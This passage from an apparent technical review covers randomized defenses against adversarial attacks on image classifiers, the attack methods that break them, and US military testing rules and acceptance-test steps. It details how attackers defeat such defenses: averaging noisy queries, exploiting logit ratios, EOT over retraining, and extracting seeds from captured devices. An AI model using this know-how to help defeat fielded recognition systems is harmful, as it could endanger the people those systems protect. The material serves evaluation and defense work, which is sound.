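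### Whether the lost points were real protection

Liu and Wei regard the fixed-seed accuracy as the genuine part of the robustness and the rest as gradient masking caused by randomness. They found that the best changes to an image under two different noise patterns had an average similarity of 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The similarity between an EOT attack and the best attack on a particular frozen pattern averaged 0.17. They consider EOT to be effectively a transfer attack, because it is optimized against the average over noise patterns and then tested on a single one.

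The comparison is partly unfair to the defense because an attacker who knows the frozen noise also knows the next draw. Some of the difference may therefore be a real gain from secrecy, the matching penny gap described in the section on proofs. Some of it also comes from attacks that fail to find the single change that works best across all draws.

*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* argues that randomness gives a real gain in robustness. An attack on 128 known noise patterns at once raised the model's loss only moderately, far less than an attack on one known pattern. But this test used a single gradient step on 128 images, so a longer attack might still succeed. In the same study, strengthening the attack from 20 steps with 10 draws to 200 steps with 20 draws lowered the random version's accuracy from 47.3% to 41.0%. The version with known noise had 16.8%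 accuracy, so keeping the noise secret added at most about 24 points for this purifier, unless a longer attack would also lower the 16.8%.

Purification seems to keep some robustness under frozen noise because it shrinks the differences between similar images. Liu and Wei took many slightly altered copies of an image, spread over a radius of about 1.0, and purified them all with the same noise. The results lay within a radius of 0.24, compared with 3.3 when the noise varied. Longer purification shrinks the differences more, and with the noise frozen, accuracy under attack rose from 0.1% after 10 steps to 23.7% after 100 and 35.3% after 150. This supports Lucas and colleagues' view that denoising provides some of the robustness without randomness.

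Frozen noise protects a fielded system only if the noise stays secret. An enemy who extracts the seed from a captured device has the same knowledge as the attacker who knows both kinds of noise. The same is true if the system draws new noise each time from a software generator and the enemy can recover the generator's starting state.

Repeated attempts can do similar damage even if the attacker hasn't captured the noise. In Kassis and colleagues' tests, DiffPure got 17.2% of attacked images right on all ten purifications. This is close to the 16.8% it got right in another study against an attacker who knew all the noise, although the two studies used different classifiers.

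### The subspace grid-sweep

A fixed-seed version also allows a test that doesn't rely on gradients. Lucas and colleagues call it the subspace grid-sweep. Even a CIFAR-10 image has too many pixel values for anyone to try every permitted change, but an evaluator can search a small slice of the possibilities exhaustively:

1. Choose between one and six directions of change, all at right angles to one another.
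2. Divide each direction into evenly spaced positions within the permitted size, and classify the image at every point of the resulting grid.
3. Classify the same number of randomly chosen points in the slice, in case errors fall between grid points.
4. Run PGD within the slice, from 1, 10 and 20 starting points.
5. Compare which images each method managed to fool.

If the grid finds errors that PGD misses, the defense probably relies on gradient masking. Lucas and colleagues used 1,001 positions along one direction. A full grid over six directions with nine positions each has 9⁶ = 531,441 points.

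Randomness would make the results hard to interpret. If a model errs on 1% of draws at every point, a sweep of 531,441 points produces about 5,300 errors even though all the points are equally hard. Classifying each point 100 times would distinguish points with high error rates from those misclassified by chance, but on hardware that runs 2,000 passes a second, it would increase the time per image from about four minutes to more than seven hours.

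Lucas and colleagues tested the sweep on k-winners-take-all, a defense with no randomness. It keeps only the k largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero, so the network's output changes abruptly and its gradients are unreliable for finding attacks. Other researchers had already shown that it masks gradients. The table gives the share of vulnerable images that each method found, out of all those found by any method, for changes with a Euclidean norm of up to 0.5.

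| Network | Grid | Random points | PGD, 1 start | PGD, 10 starts | PGD, 20 starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 98% | 99% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| k-winners-take-all | 95% | 88% | 63% | 86% | 91% |

PGD with ten starts found every vulnerable image on the undefended network but missed 14% on the defended one, where even 20 starts missed some that the other methods found. The difference was largest in slices with six directions, where the grid found all the vulnerable images and PGD with 20 starts found 83%. More starts narrowed the difference, so an evaluator who ran PGD only once would have been misled the most.

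The sweep can show that PGD is missing errors, but it can't measure robust accuracy. If the directions are random, a slice with six of them captures about 4% of the length of a typical change to a CIFAR-10 image. The sweep therefore tends to find errors only on images very close to a decision boundary, so finding none is weak evidence of robustness.

Lucas and colleagues did not report sweeps of their fixed-seed versions of smoothing, EBM-Def or DiffPure. A sweep of DiffPure would be slow because each point needs a full purification. With 100 denoising steps and the same hardware, the six-direction grid would take about seven and a half hours per image, and three directions with 21 positions each would take about eight minutes.

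## Experiments with attackers who can only query or copy the system

Most attackers in the experiments above had the model's weights and could compute gradients. An attacker without the weights has to work from the system's answers or from a copy of the system. Randomness has worked best against these attackers, partly because the tests assume they never obtain the real model.

### Why noise disturbs query attacks

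Many systems return a probability for each label, which score-based attacks use in place of a gradient. The attacker submits the current image and a slightly changed copy, then compares the two probabilities for the true class. Some attacks estimate the gradient from many such comparisons. Others, such as Square Attack, use each comparison only to decide whether to keep a random change.

Suppose the true class has a probability of 0.900, and a small change to the image would lower it to 0.898. If the defense adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each answer, an attacker who compares one answer for each image will correctly identify which probability is lower only 51% of the time. Averaging repeated answers can raise this to 98%, but takes about 5,000 queries for each image.

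An attacker with the weights avoids this problem, since backpropagation gives the exact gradient for a given draw without subtracting one noisy number from another. Against an attacker who can only query the model, the defender needs very little noise. The noise only has to hide the difference between the model's outputs on two nearly identical images, which is usually much smaller than the gap between the top label and the next one, so it rarely changes the label. This is the best argument for randomness as a defense, but it weakens when the attacker takes larger steps. If a change lowers the probability by 0.02 instead of 0.002, 50 queries per image are enough.

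### Query budgets and the cost of averaging

*Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021) adds a little Gaussian noise to the image at every query. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2024) instead adds noise inside the network and recommends adding it at the layer just before the output.

Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, re-ran both defenses and compared them with their own, which multiplies the logits (the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities) by a new random positive number m for each query. If two classes have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, m = 0.5 turns them into 0.55 and 0.45, and m = 10 turns them into 0.98 and 0.02. The order of the classes never changes, so the defense does not change the model's accuracy.

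The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 0.05 and make up to 10,000 queries per image against a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Without a defense, Square Attack fooled the network on every image, after 115 queries on average. The table gives its success rate against each defense when the attacker averages several answers for every comparison.

| Defense | No averaging | 10 answers | 25 answers | 50 answers | 100 answers |
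|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on the input (standard deviation 0.01) | 89.8% | 82.7% | 97.0% | 92.8% | 83.7% |
| Noise inside the network | 70.9% | 71.6% | 84.9% | 86.6% | 83.9% |
| Logit scaling, m from 0.5 to 10 | 59.9% | 55.5% | 62.5% | 72.2% | 74.1% |
| Logit scaling, m from 0.5 to 1,000 | 43.1% | 42.5% | 75.7% | 70.1% | 73.2% |

Averaging 25 answers raised the success rate against the widest scaling from 43% to 76%. Too much averaging hurts the attacker, because using 100 answers per comparison allows only 100 steps within the query budget. Against logit scaling, successful attacks that averaged at least 25 answers took between about 630 and 2,200 queries on average. The randomness therefore made an attack take roughly 5 to 19 times as many queries, and even the best attack in the table left about a quarter of the images correctly classified. When the permitted change was doubled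 to 0.1 per pixel value, Square Attack succeeded on 85% to 94% of images against logit scaling without any averaging.

Dashtbani and colleagues also varied the query budget without averaging. Against the widest scaling, the success rate rose only from 44.5% at 1,000 queries to 46.2% at 10,000, which they took as a sign of genuine robustness. The averaging results suggest instead that the attack got stuck. When m is small, the returned confidence is misleadingly low, so Square Attack accepts the change as a large improvement and then rejects later changes because they cannot match that value. An attacker can avoid this by measuring the current image again at every comparison.

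Logit scaling may also have a weakness that an attacker can exploit without averaging. In the paper's threat model, the system returns the scaled logits. Suppose the three highest logits are 5, 4 and 1. The gap between the first and second is a quarter of the gap between the first and third, whatever m is. One of the losses in AutoAttack uses a ratio of this kind, so an attacker who runs Square Attack on that loss should do about as well as against an undefended model. Dashtbani and colleagues used averaging as their adaptive attack and did not report a test of such a ratio. If the system returns probabilities, the attacker can recover the same ratio from their logarithms, unless m is so large that all but the top probability round to zero. With m between 0.5 and 1,000, m is below 10 in about one query in 100.

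The defense also gives no protection against attacks that use only the label, as the paper acknowledges. These attacks typically need thousands of queries, while score-based attacks need dozens. A designer could limit every attacker to labels by not returning scores, which requires no randomness.

### Distorting the scores without randomness

Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, argue that random defenses fail because attackers can average the randomness away. Their defense is deterministic, so repeating a query gives the same answer and averaging doesn't help. For each image, it computes how the true scores respond to changes in the pixels, then returns altered probabilities that point the attacker in a wrong direction. It keeps the top label and limits the total change in the probabilities to 0.5.

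With a budget of 1,000 queries on CIFAR-10, Square Attack succeeded on 31% of images against this defense, compared with 47% against logit scaling, 81% against input noise and 99% without a defense. The adaptive tests are less convincing, because the adaptive attacks were probably weaker than the ordinary Square Attack they were meant to improve on. On ImageNet with a vision transformer, Javeri and colleagues tried averaging ten answers, which succeeded on 24% of images, and an attack called Pendulum, which succeeded on 30%. They treat the 30% as the worst case, but the ordinary Square Attack succeeded on 34% against the same kind of network.

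Dashtbani and colleagues designed Pendulum to break an earlier deterministic defense that makes the attacker's loss rise and fall like a sine wave. Pendulum reverses direction after a fixed number of failed steps. It raised Square Attack's success rate against that defense from 46% to 81%, so a deterministic defense can also fail once an attacker knows how it distorts the loss.

If a fixed distortion protects about as well as a random one, the benefit comes mainly from hiding the accurate scores. That benefit disappears when the attacker has a copy of the network and can read the scores before the defense alters them. The output randomization that Martin and colleagues tested for military use failed in the same way.

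### Models made after delivery

In the defense of Song and colleagues, a car hides whole models, instead of scores, from attackers by retraining randomly altered copies of its factory model. Retraining 20 copies to recognize German traffic signs took about 45 minutes on an NVIDIA Jetson, a small computer for vehicles and robots.

Song and colleagues assumed that the attacker has the factory model and the training data but not the random numbers used on the car. They attacked the factory model with Carlini and Wagner's (C&W) method, which searches for the smallest change that fools a model. All of the resulting images fooled the factory model. A majority vote of 20 retrained copies classified up to 98% of them correctly on CIFAR-10 and on the traffic signs. When any disagreement among the copies counted as an alarm, three copies detected about half of the attacks and 20 copies detected more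 than 90%.

That alarm also went off for more than 20% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images. On traffic signs, a less sensitive setting flagged 4% of unaltered images. Nearly every attack failed at this setting when a person classified the flagged images, but the driver would have to check the false alarms too. Running 20 networks per image is slow, so the car can stop once enough of them agree. Even when it required unanimity, it needed 8.4 networks on average and took half as long as running all 20.

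Song and colleagues found that transfer to a new model rose as they allowed more distortion, so their decision to use the smallest changes in the main tests favors the defense. They did so because an attacker would want to stay unnoticed, but this matters less to someone painting a vehicle.

Song and colleagues also did not test an attacker who runs the defender's own retraining procedure. Their threat model lets the attacker train models on the same data, so the attacker could perturb and retrain 20 copies of the factory model and build one image that fools most of them. This is EOT with the retraining procedure as the random transformation, and it requires only a sample from the distribution that produced the car's copies, not the copies themselves. Song and colleagues call the copies "quasi-secret" because an attacker who knows the factory model and the procedure already knows a good deal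 about them, but they did not measure how much this knowledge helps the attacker.

### Pools that expire

*Morphence* uses a similar method but adds adversarial training and limits how many queries each pool of models answers. In the main experiments, each pool has ten copies of a model. The system retrains each copy on differently transformed images, then trains some copies on adversarial examples. For every query, it runs all ten and returns the answer of the most confident one. The same image therefore gets the same answer until the pool expires, after 1,000 queries in the tests.

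The table compares it with a single adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10. The table gives two figures for the pool, one with eight of the ten models adversarially trained and one with nine. Attackers could change each pixel value by up to 0.3, a large change.

| Attack | Fixed adversarially trained network | *Morphence* pool |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 84.6%, 82.7% |
| C&W, with knowledge of the base model | 1.3% | 44.5%, 40.9% |
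| Query attack that estimates gradients | 59.1% | 60.9%, 62.8% |
| One-step attack on a copied model | 39.3% | 39.8%, 40.8% |
| C&W on a copied model | 54.7% | 58.1%, 55.0% |

*Morphence* calls the attack in the second row white-box, but the attacker knows only the base model and none of the models in the pool. The fixed network's accuracy of 1.3% suggests that its attacker had direct access to that network. The gap of about 40 points is thus between accuracy under a transfer attack and accuracy under a direct one. In the last three rows, the attackers had the same access to both systems, and the pool was 0.3 to 3.8 points more accurate. Its advantage is clearer on unaltered images, where it avoids most of the accuracy loss that adversarial training usually causes.

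Switching between models also contributes less to the defense than the overall accuracy suggests. In a test on handwritten digits, four models without adversarial training reached about 18% accuracy under a one-step attack, compared with 10% for the undefended network. The full pool of ten, half of them adversarially trained, reached 71%.

*Morphence* also tested whether old attacks survive a renewal. The attacker built images by querying the first pool, and the evaluators then submitted them to the next four. Of the images that had fooled the first pool, 13% still worked on handwritten digits and 79% on CIFAR-10, so renewal gave little protection on CIFAR-10. The later pools come from the same base model and the same data, and retraining on transformed images had lowered the average transfer between models on CIFAR-10 only from 84% to 78% for this attack.

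The deadline also has to leave time to train the next pool. At 30 frames a second, a camera uses up 1,000 answers in 33 seconds. Training ten new models at the speed of Song's board would take about 22 minutes, during which the camera takes about 40,000 frames. A vehicle that trained its own pools would have to keep each one for at least that long, and longer with adversarial training.

In *Morphence-2.0*, Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete (2022) add a detector that sends suspicious images to the adversarially trained models and ordinary ones to the rest. They report better results than the first version on both kinds of image. An attacker who knows the design can also try to fool the detector, so that an altered image goes to the weaker models.

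### Different models on different devices

*What's in the box?!* (2021), from the German security research center CISPA, trains a set of models that do the same job but share as few adversarial examples as possible, and puts one on each device. An attacker who captures one device and attacks its model should then learn little about the others. On CIFAR-10, the paper reports much lower transfer of adversarial examples between models than an existing method for diversifying ensembles, and higher average robust accuracy than a set of adversarially trained models, without losing accuracy on unaltered images.

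This design suits a fleet better than having every vehicle carry the whole pool, but its value depends on how many vehicles the enemy captures. An attacker with several captured models can build one image to fool all of them, and the results of Qin and colleagues suggest that the same image may also fool the rest. It is harder to train hundreds of models so that attacks rarely transfer between any two than to train a few, so a large fleet would probably have to reuse some models.

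### Attacks on moving-target malware detectors

Rashid and Such's 2023 study of malware detectors tested several moving-target defenses under different threat models. Transfer attacks and query attacks evaded detection at high rates for both Android and Windows malware. Attackers could also probe a defense to learn its settings and how it produced its predictions.

*Morphence* addresses the same danger. It renews its pool of models because an attacker who guesses the pool's size could work out from the predictions which model answers each query. Malware is a harsher test than a camera on a vehicle in one respect, because a malware writer can often submit a file to a detector again and again in private, at almost no cost. The malware results are therefore good evidence that changing models does not stop an attacker with that kind of access, but weaker evidence about one who must alter a physical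 object for each attempt.

### Secret keys

A defense can also keep a single secret and change nothing else, as MoNet's pixel key and the malware detector's file encryption, described earlier, do. Kerckhoffs's principle permits such a secret but implies that the key should be easy to replace, because keys get stolen. A password is easy to replace, but the key to an image transformation usually is not, since a classifier trained on images scrambled under one key fails under another. Changing the key means retraining the model. Giving every vehicle its own key therefore means training a model for each one, while if all vehicles share a key, an attacker who captures one vehicle can get the key for all of them.

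An attacker who has the classifier's weights may not need the key. The attacker can train a substitute for the secret transformation, adjusting it until the classifier labels ordinary images correctly again, and then compute gradients through the substitute. *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations* (Rusu, Calian and colleagues, 2022) introduced an attack designed for keyed defenses that defeated an earlier defense. The paper's own keyed defense held up better against the same attack. There is therefore little evidence that a keyed defense works if it has been tested only against standard attacks, even if the key is safe.

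The retrained models in Song's car are a better kind of secret, because the car can replace them in under an hour without a new release from the factory. But retraining with new random numbers doesn't protect the car if images that an attacker builds on their own retrained copies also fool the car's copies.

### How a military attacker compares

An enemy can rarely send 2,000 images to a fielded recognition system and read the probabilities. They have to place an object in front of the sensor, and they usually see at most the system's reaction, such as whether a drone turns or a weapon fires. Adding noise to the scores therefore hides information that this attacker never sees. Randomness in the label matters more, because each new frame gives the attacker another attempt.

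An enemy who captures a unit can average over as many queries as needed, since 10,000 queries take about five and a half minutes at 30 images a second. The enemy may also be able to read out the weights and remove the random step altogether. Encrypted storage and tamper-resistant hardware may delay this, but the protection then comes from the hardware. Defenses that distort only the scores are useful mainly for a service that accepts images from outsiders, returns probabilities and runs on machines that never leave the operator's building.

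An enemy can also prepare attacks without querying or capturing the system. A contractor may have started from a public model that the enemy can download, and the enemy can photograph the same kinds of vehicle for training data. This attacker resembles the one tested by Song and colleagues and in *Morphence*, who knows the base model but not the models derived from it. In the tests by Song and colleagues, new models resisted most of the attacks that minimized the change to the input. In *Morphence*'s tests on color photographs, most of the stronger attacks built against one pool of models still worked after the pool was replaced. The defense in the black-box experiments of Martin and colleagues also depended on attacks not transferring from the enemy's surrogate.

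*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (RAND, 2022) examined attacks that hide objects from military recognition systems and concluded that many are impractical, because they require detailed knowledge of the system and unrealistic control over what the sensor receives. It added that older methods of concealment are often cheaper and more effective.

Its experiments rely mainly on white-box attacks, the best case for the attacker. An attack that fails with full knowledge of the model will very likely fail without it, so these experiments can support the skeptical conclusion. A successful white-box attack is weaker evidence of what a real enemy could do, unless that enemy has captured the system.

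If RAND is right that an enemy's main difficulty is learning about the model, randomness is also less valuable, because keeping a fixed model secret already exploits that difficulty. Random answers add protection mostly against an enemy who can query the system thousands of times but cannot obtain it, and few battlefield systems face such an enemy.

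## What military programs and test rules show

As of early December 2026, no armed force appears to have published an acceptance test of a randomized defense in a fielded recognition system. The public evidence comes from a DARPA research program on machine-learning defenses in general, the Pentagon's rules for testing AI systems, and a 2026 request for testing software. None of it measures how well randomness works in service, but it indicates what a vendor of a randomized defense would have to prove, and to whom.

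### DARPA's GARD program

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, gave the fullest public account of the program's aims in its 2019 call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)*. The agency planned 48 months of work in three phases, with some contractors developing theory and defenses and another building a test bed. DARPA barred any bidder from winning both kinds of work so that no contractor would evaluate its own defense.

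DARPA wanted defenses tested against white-box attackers, black-box attackers and "blind" attackers, who know little about the system and cannot query it. Blind attackers rely on transfer, and DARPA pointed out that their attacks get past defenses that only hide the model. The hidden pools and retrained copies described earlier have this weakness. The schedule added black-box attacks in phase 2 and white-box attacks in phase 3.

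The call limited the program to published attacks, and inventing new ones was out of scope for contractors. The test-bed team had to add attacks as researchers published them and adapt them to each test scenario. EOT and BPDA were already public in 2019, so GARD could use both. But an adaptive attack often has to be new, because it targets a particular defense. For example, Sitawarin and colleagues' attack on random transforms appeared only in 2022, and until then a program that waited for published attacks could have rated such a defense highly.

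### How a weak attack changes GARD's scores

DARPA defined two main scores. Let N be the accuracy of an undefended model without an attack and P its accuracy under attack. M is the accuracy of the new defense under attack, and B is that of a standard defense, such as adversarial training. The scores are

Defense Figure of Merit (DFOM) = (M − P) / (N − P)

Defense Improvement over Baseline Defense (DIBD) = (M − P) / (B − P)

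DFOM is the share of the lost accuracy that the new defense restores. DIBD compares the restored accuracy with what the standard defense restores. For images, DARPA aimed for a DFOM above 0.3 and a DIBD above 1.3 in phase 1, above 0.7 and 2 in phase 2, and above 0.95 and 3 in phase 3.

The tuned random transforms of Sitawarin and colleagues were not a GARD entry, but their Imagenette results show how much these scores depend on the attack. The undefended network had N = 95.4% and P = 0%, and adversarial training gave B = 37.1%.

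| Attack on the random transforms | Accuracy left (M) | DFOM | DIBD | Highest phase goal met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, randomized mode | 88.6% | 0.93 | 2.39 | Phase 2 |
| Standard EOT | 70.8% | 0.74 | 1.91 | Phase 1 |
| The stronger attack of 2022 | 6.3% | 0.07 | 0.17 | None |

The calculation keeps B fixed, although a weaker attack might leave the baseline network somewhat more accurate. Even so, the same defense meets the phase 2 goal under one attack and misses every goal under another.

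DARPA warned that a third measure, N − M, can be gamed with a weak attack. DFOM and DIBD have the same weakness whenever the attack breaks the undefended model but works poorly against the defended one, as happens with gradient masking.

Some of the goals were also unreachable in ordinary cases. With the figures above, a defense that restored all of the lost accuracy would have a DIBD of only 2.57. The phase 3 goal for sound and video was a DIBD above 100, which is possible only if the standard defense restores less than 1% of the lost accuracy. These goals are best read as ambitions, not as contract thresholds.

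DARPA asked for histograms of the scores because scores vary from one random sample of test images to the next. Its call has no comparable instruction for defenses whose answers vary on the same image, such as how many times to test each image.

DARPA asked for measurements of each defense's computation, running time and energy use. Large ensembles and purifiers with long denoising chains would do poorly on these measures, however robust they were.

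The program also excluded attacks on military systems and the use of military datasets. Its image tests were to use datasets on the scale of ImageNet, with infrared or depth images added later. At least one test per phase had to involve the physical world. A good GARD score would therefore be evidence about a method, but a buyer would still need to test the method on the relevant sensor and targets.

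### Armory and the tools that GARD left behind

GARD's public tools came from Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research, according to DARPA's *GARD* page. The test bed, Armory, runs a defense against chosen attacks in set scenarios. According to DARPA (2021), researchers can alter these scenarios, and Armory takes its attacks from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a Python library that also covers poisoning and model theft. The library began at IBM, and GARD "made it better", the program's manager, Bruce Draper, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA’s New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*.

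Another GARD tool is APRICOT, a dataset for studying physical adversarial patches against object detectors. Google contributed a set of "test dummies", each representing a common way to build a defense, for researchers to practice on. ExecutiveGov (2021) reported that the program manager's stated aim was to teach people how their ideas really work and how to avoid common mistakes. This teaching is probably the part of GARD most useful for judging randomized defenses, since most of the errors described in earlier sections were errors of evaluation.

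A test bed makes attacks repeatable, but an evaluator still has to choose them and adjust their settings. If an attack samples a randomized defense's randomness only once per step, the test can overstate the defense's robustness every time it is run.

Armory's published tables include defenses that fail. Armory's *Audio ASR Baseline Evaluation* compares a speech recognizer, Deep Speech 2, with and without a defense. The defense raised the word error rate from 0.10 to 0.13 on clean speech, from 0.46 to 0.53 under a PGD attack 20 decibels quieter than the speech, and from 0.27 to 0.36 under an attack called Kenansville at the same level. Treating accuracy as one minus the error rate gives DFOM scores of −0.19 and −0.53 for the two attacks, where a negative score means that the defense made the recognizer worse. These results concern speech and do not isolate the effect of randomness, but buyers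 need results like these, and vendors have little reason to publish them.

DARPA told bidders for its GARD program to assume a December 2019 start, which would put its end in late 2023. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of armory-testbed* lists a version made for the program's seventh evaluation and a later release in October 2023. The developers then reworked the code into *Armory-library* for users outside the program. Ecosyste.ms also reproduces a notice reserving the original for GARD's contractors. DARPA's page on the program describes the tools but gives no robust accuracy for any defense, randomized or fixed.

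Draper also said that a related program would address the military more specifically. DARPA's SABER program has this focus. It aims to build a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack AI-enabled battlefield systems. This is closer to an acceptance test than GARD was, because a red team can design an attack for the specific system it is testing.

### What the operational test manual requires

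The main binding text is the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect on December 9, 2024. It covers operational testing, which checks whether a system works in realistic use, and live-fire testing, which checks how well it survives attack and how lethal it is. The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) still presented the manual on its web page *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information* at the end of March 2026, which suggests it was still in force then.

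Under the manual, live-fire testers "must" include evasion, which the glossary defines as a deliberate attempt to manipulate or deceive an AI system, and interrogation, which means questioning a system to learn about it, as a query attacker does. But the manual does not require the attacks to be adaptive. A team that ran a one-step attack on a randomized defense could reasonably claim to have tested evasion, although the 2018 evaluation of stochastic activation pruning shows that passing such a test is weak evidence of robustness.

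The manual also requires testing of extraction, which the glossary defines as retrieving information or features from data using AI techniques. In machine-learning security, extraction usually means copying a model by querying it, which would give a black-box attacker a good surrogate. A program office could follow the glossary's definition and never test whether an enemy can copy the model.

The Department of Defense requires much more access. Program managers must make the developer's datasets and trained models available to the test team. Test organizations are to help write contracts that secure access to model architectures, trained parameters, training methods and software emulations. These terms should let testers compute gradients, which a white-box test needs. But they omit the code that makes the random draws, the distribution the draws come from, and the seed. In a randomized defense,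 these can matter as much as the weights, and a vendor could argue that they are not part of the trained model.

The stated purpose of this access is to let testers evaluate the developer's performance results. The wording does not prohibit them from also using it to build an attack, but a program manager with a tight schedule may settle for checking the developer's results.

### Random answers under the manual

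The manual notes that AI models are often stochastic, and it instructs testers to consider that the same training data can produce different models in different training runs. It gives no instructions for cases where one finished model gives different answers to the same image.

A test that runs each image once can give the same score to a system that always fails on the same 10 of 100 images and to one that has a 10% chance of failing each time it sees any image. An enemy who gets repeated tries gains far more against the second system, as with the Nag Factor.

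Differential testing, one of the advanced methods the manual recommends, could also mislead testers. They compare similar implementations and treat any disagreement as a sign of a fault. But two identical copies of a randomized defense will sometimes disagree by design, so testers would need to know the normal rate of disagreement before they could recognize a real fault.

Testers must also consider each model in a system as well as the combined outcome, so the vendor of an ensemble could not report only the accuracy of the vote. This would help expose a pool with one weak network, the problem that shortened the games in Ares. The manual also tells testers to evaluate the effects of compressing or converting a model for the hardware in the field. This matters for purifiers, which a designer may have to shorten to fit on a vehicle.

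Moving-target defenses fit the test rules less easily. Test plans must state when and how often models are trained, and identify the testing that each newly trained model requires. Testers could not run an operational test on every *Morphence* pool, because each lasts about 33 seconds of video, so they would have to judge the process that generates the pools. The manual also asks test organizations to support ways to return a fielded system to an earlier version if it misbehaves, but the enemy may have already studied the earlier version of a moving-target defense.

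The Department of Defense excluded generative AI from the manual until test procedures for it mature. The manual plainly covers the classifier in DiffPure, but it may or may not cover the diffusion model that purifies the classifier's inputs, because that model is generative. An acceptance test that left out the diffusion model would test a different system.

### Guidance that does not bind

The Pentagon also has a guide for testing during development, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). In slides about the Pentagon's AI test guidance, CSIAC (2025) explained that instructions and manuals set requirements, while guidebooks give practitioners detail on how to carry them out. So if a program office wants a randomized defense tested with adaptive attacks, the safest place to require them is the contract.

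The operational test office, DOT&E, helps testers choose tools by describing GARD and its public tools on its website. But the office in charge of developmental testing acknowledges in the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that the methods and tools for assessing AI are "still emerging". In *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, the Federation of American Scientists found critical gaps in policy and urged the Pentagon to move beyond evaluations led by vendors or improvised by offices.

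NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning is not a military rule, but it is more useful on randomness. It lists randomized smoothing, adversarial training and formal verification as defenses that have proved resilient to evasion. That endorsement covers defenses that average over random draws and certify the result, so it does not support a vendor whose defense only makes its next answer hard to predict. NIST defines a white-box attacker as one who knows the defenses as well as the model, and a contract that used this definition would settle whether testers may see the code that makes the random draws.

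### The 2026 request for an evaluation harness

In March 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies for software to test AI systems, in a project named MYSTIC DEPOT. The two offices wanted a vendor-neutral "harness" that could assess any AI system against the government's own criteria rigorously and reproducibly, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026).

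The specification called for a harness with an interface to the models, an engine to run tests, a scoring system, reporting, and continuous monitoring. It would have to run on unclassified networks, in classified clouds and on machines with no outside connection, and simulate poor communications. It would also have to automate red-teaming, including "the execution of adversarial prompts and attack patterns". Companies had to propose ways of building benchmarks that resist gaming, and ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals* reports that the benchmarks should use open models to set fair performance baselines. Military Times' *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (2026) reports that another aim was to find out whether people working with AI do better than either alone.

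A harness like this would make it harder for vendors to choose their own tests, but it would help less with randomized defenses unless it went beyond the features in these reports. A common interface for any vendor's system is likely to pass only inputs and outputs, while EOT with exact gradients needs access to the model's internals. A stored library of attack patterns has the same limit as GARD's published attacks, since a pattern made for one defense may fail against another that is no stronger. The mention of prompts suggests that the offices had language models in mind at least as much as image recognition.

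Testers also need to define reproducibility when the system under test is random. The harness could fix the seed to get the same answer every time, but the tested system would then differ from the one in the field. Or it could repeat each input many times and report a rate with an error margin, which takes far more computation. The published descriptions don't specify which method to use.

Companies had until March 24 to respond, less than two weeks after the request appeared. The Defense Innovation Unit's general purchasing procedure, *Commercial Solutions Opening (CSO)* (2026), does not require a request to lead to an award. No award or results from the harness had become public by December 4, 2026.

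## What an acceptance test must do before randomness counts

The Pentagon's test manual has no instructions for a model that gives different answers to the same image, but researchers have worked out most of what such a test needs. Published guidelines alone have not prevented bad tests. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) notes that the 13 defenses broken in 2020 came out after researchers had published evaluation guidelines. Those guidelines, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, warn that a completely ineffective defense could satisfy every item on their checklist.

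A buyer therefore needs a pass rule as well as a list of attacks. A sensible rule gives a randomized defense credit only for robust accuracy that a fixed model cannot match under an equally strong attack. The eight steps below lead to that comparison.

### Step 1: Write down the claim

Athalye and colleagues ask designers for specific, testable claims, such as 90% accuracy against changes of up to 0.031 per pixel value by an attacker with full white-box access. A claim about a randomized recognition system also needs a number of looks. Here is an invented example:

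*The system labels at least 50% of the test images correctly on every one of 100 looks. The attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8/255, holds a captured unit, can query it without limit, and knows everything except the next random draw.*

The claim specifies 100 looks because a system that errs once in every 20 frames could otherwise meet it. It specifies a captured unit because the vendor could otherwise test against an attacker who has never seen the models. A claim should also give the accuracy on unaltered images and, if the system can refuse to answer, how often it refuses on those images.

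A limit on queries or looks makes sense if the system enforces it or the situation imposes it, but a limit on the attacker's computation is artificial, as Athalye and colleagues argue.

A cap of 8/255 on pixel changes does not describe attacks that use paint or camouflage. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* concedes that small pixel changes match real threats poorly, but argues that a model that fails against them will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks. Testing small changes is therefore an easy way to reject a defense. A vendor who wants a defense credited with resisting painted patterns has to state how much of the object a pattern may cover, and the evaluators have to test resistance to those patterns separately.

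### Step 2: Obtain the weights, the code and control of the seed

The vendor should deliver the trained model that will go into service, the full code, the distribution of the random draws, and a way to set the seed. A single command should run the whole defense on one image. Testing takes longer when code is missing. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* reports that in the 2018 study of nine defenses, rebuilding the defenses took five times longer than attacking them.

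The same guidelines let the vendor keep a secret if the vendor can easily replace it and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. The next random draw meets both conditions. A fixed random vector that the system adds to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

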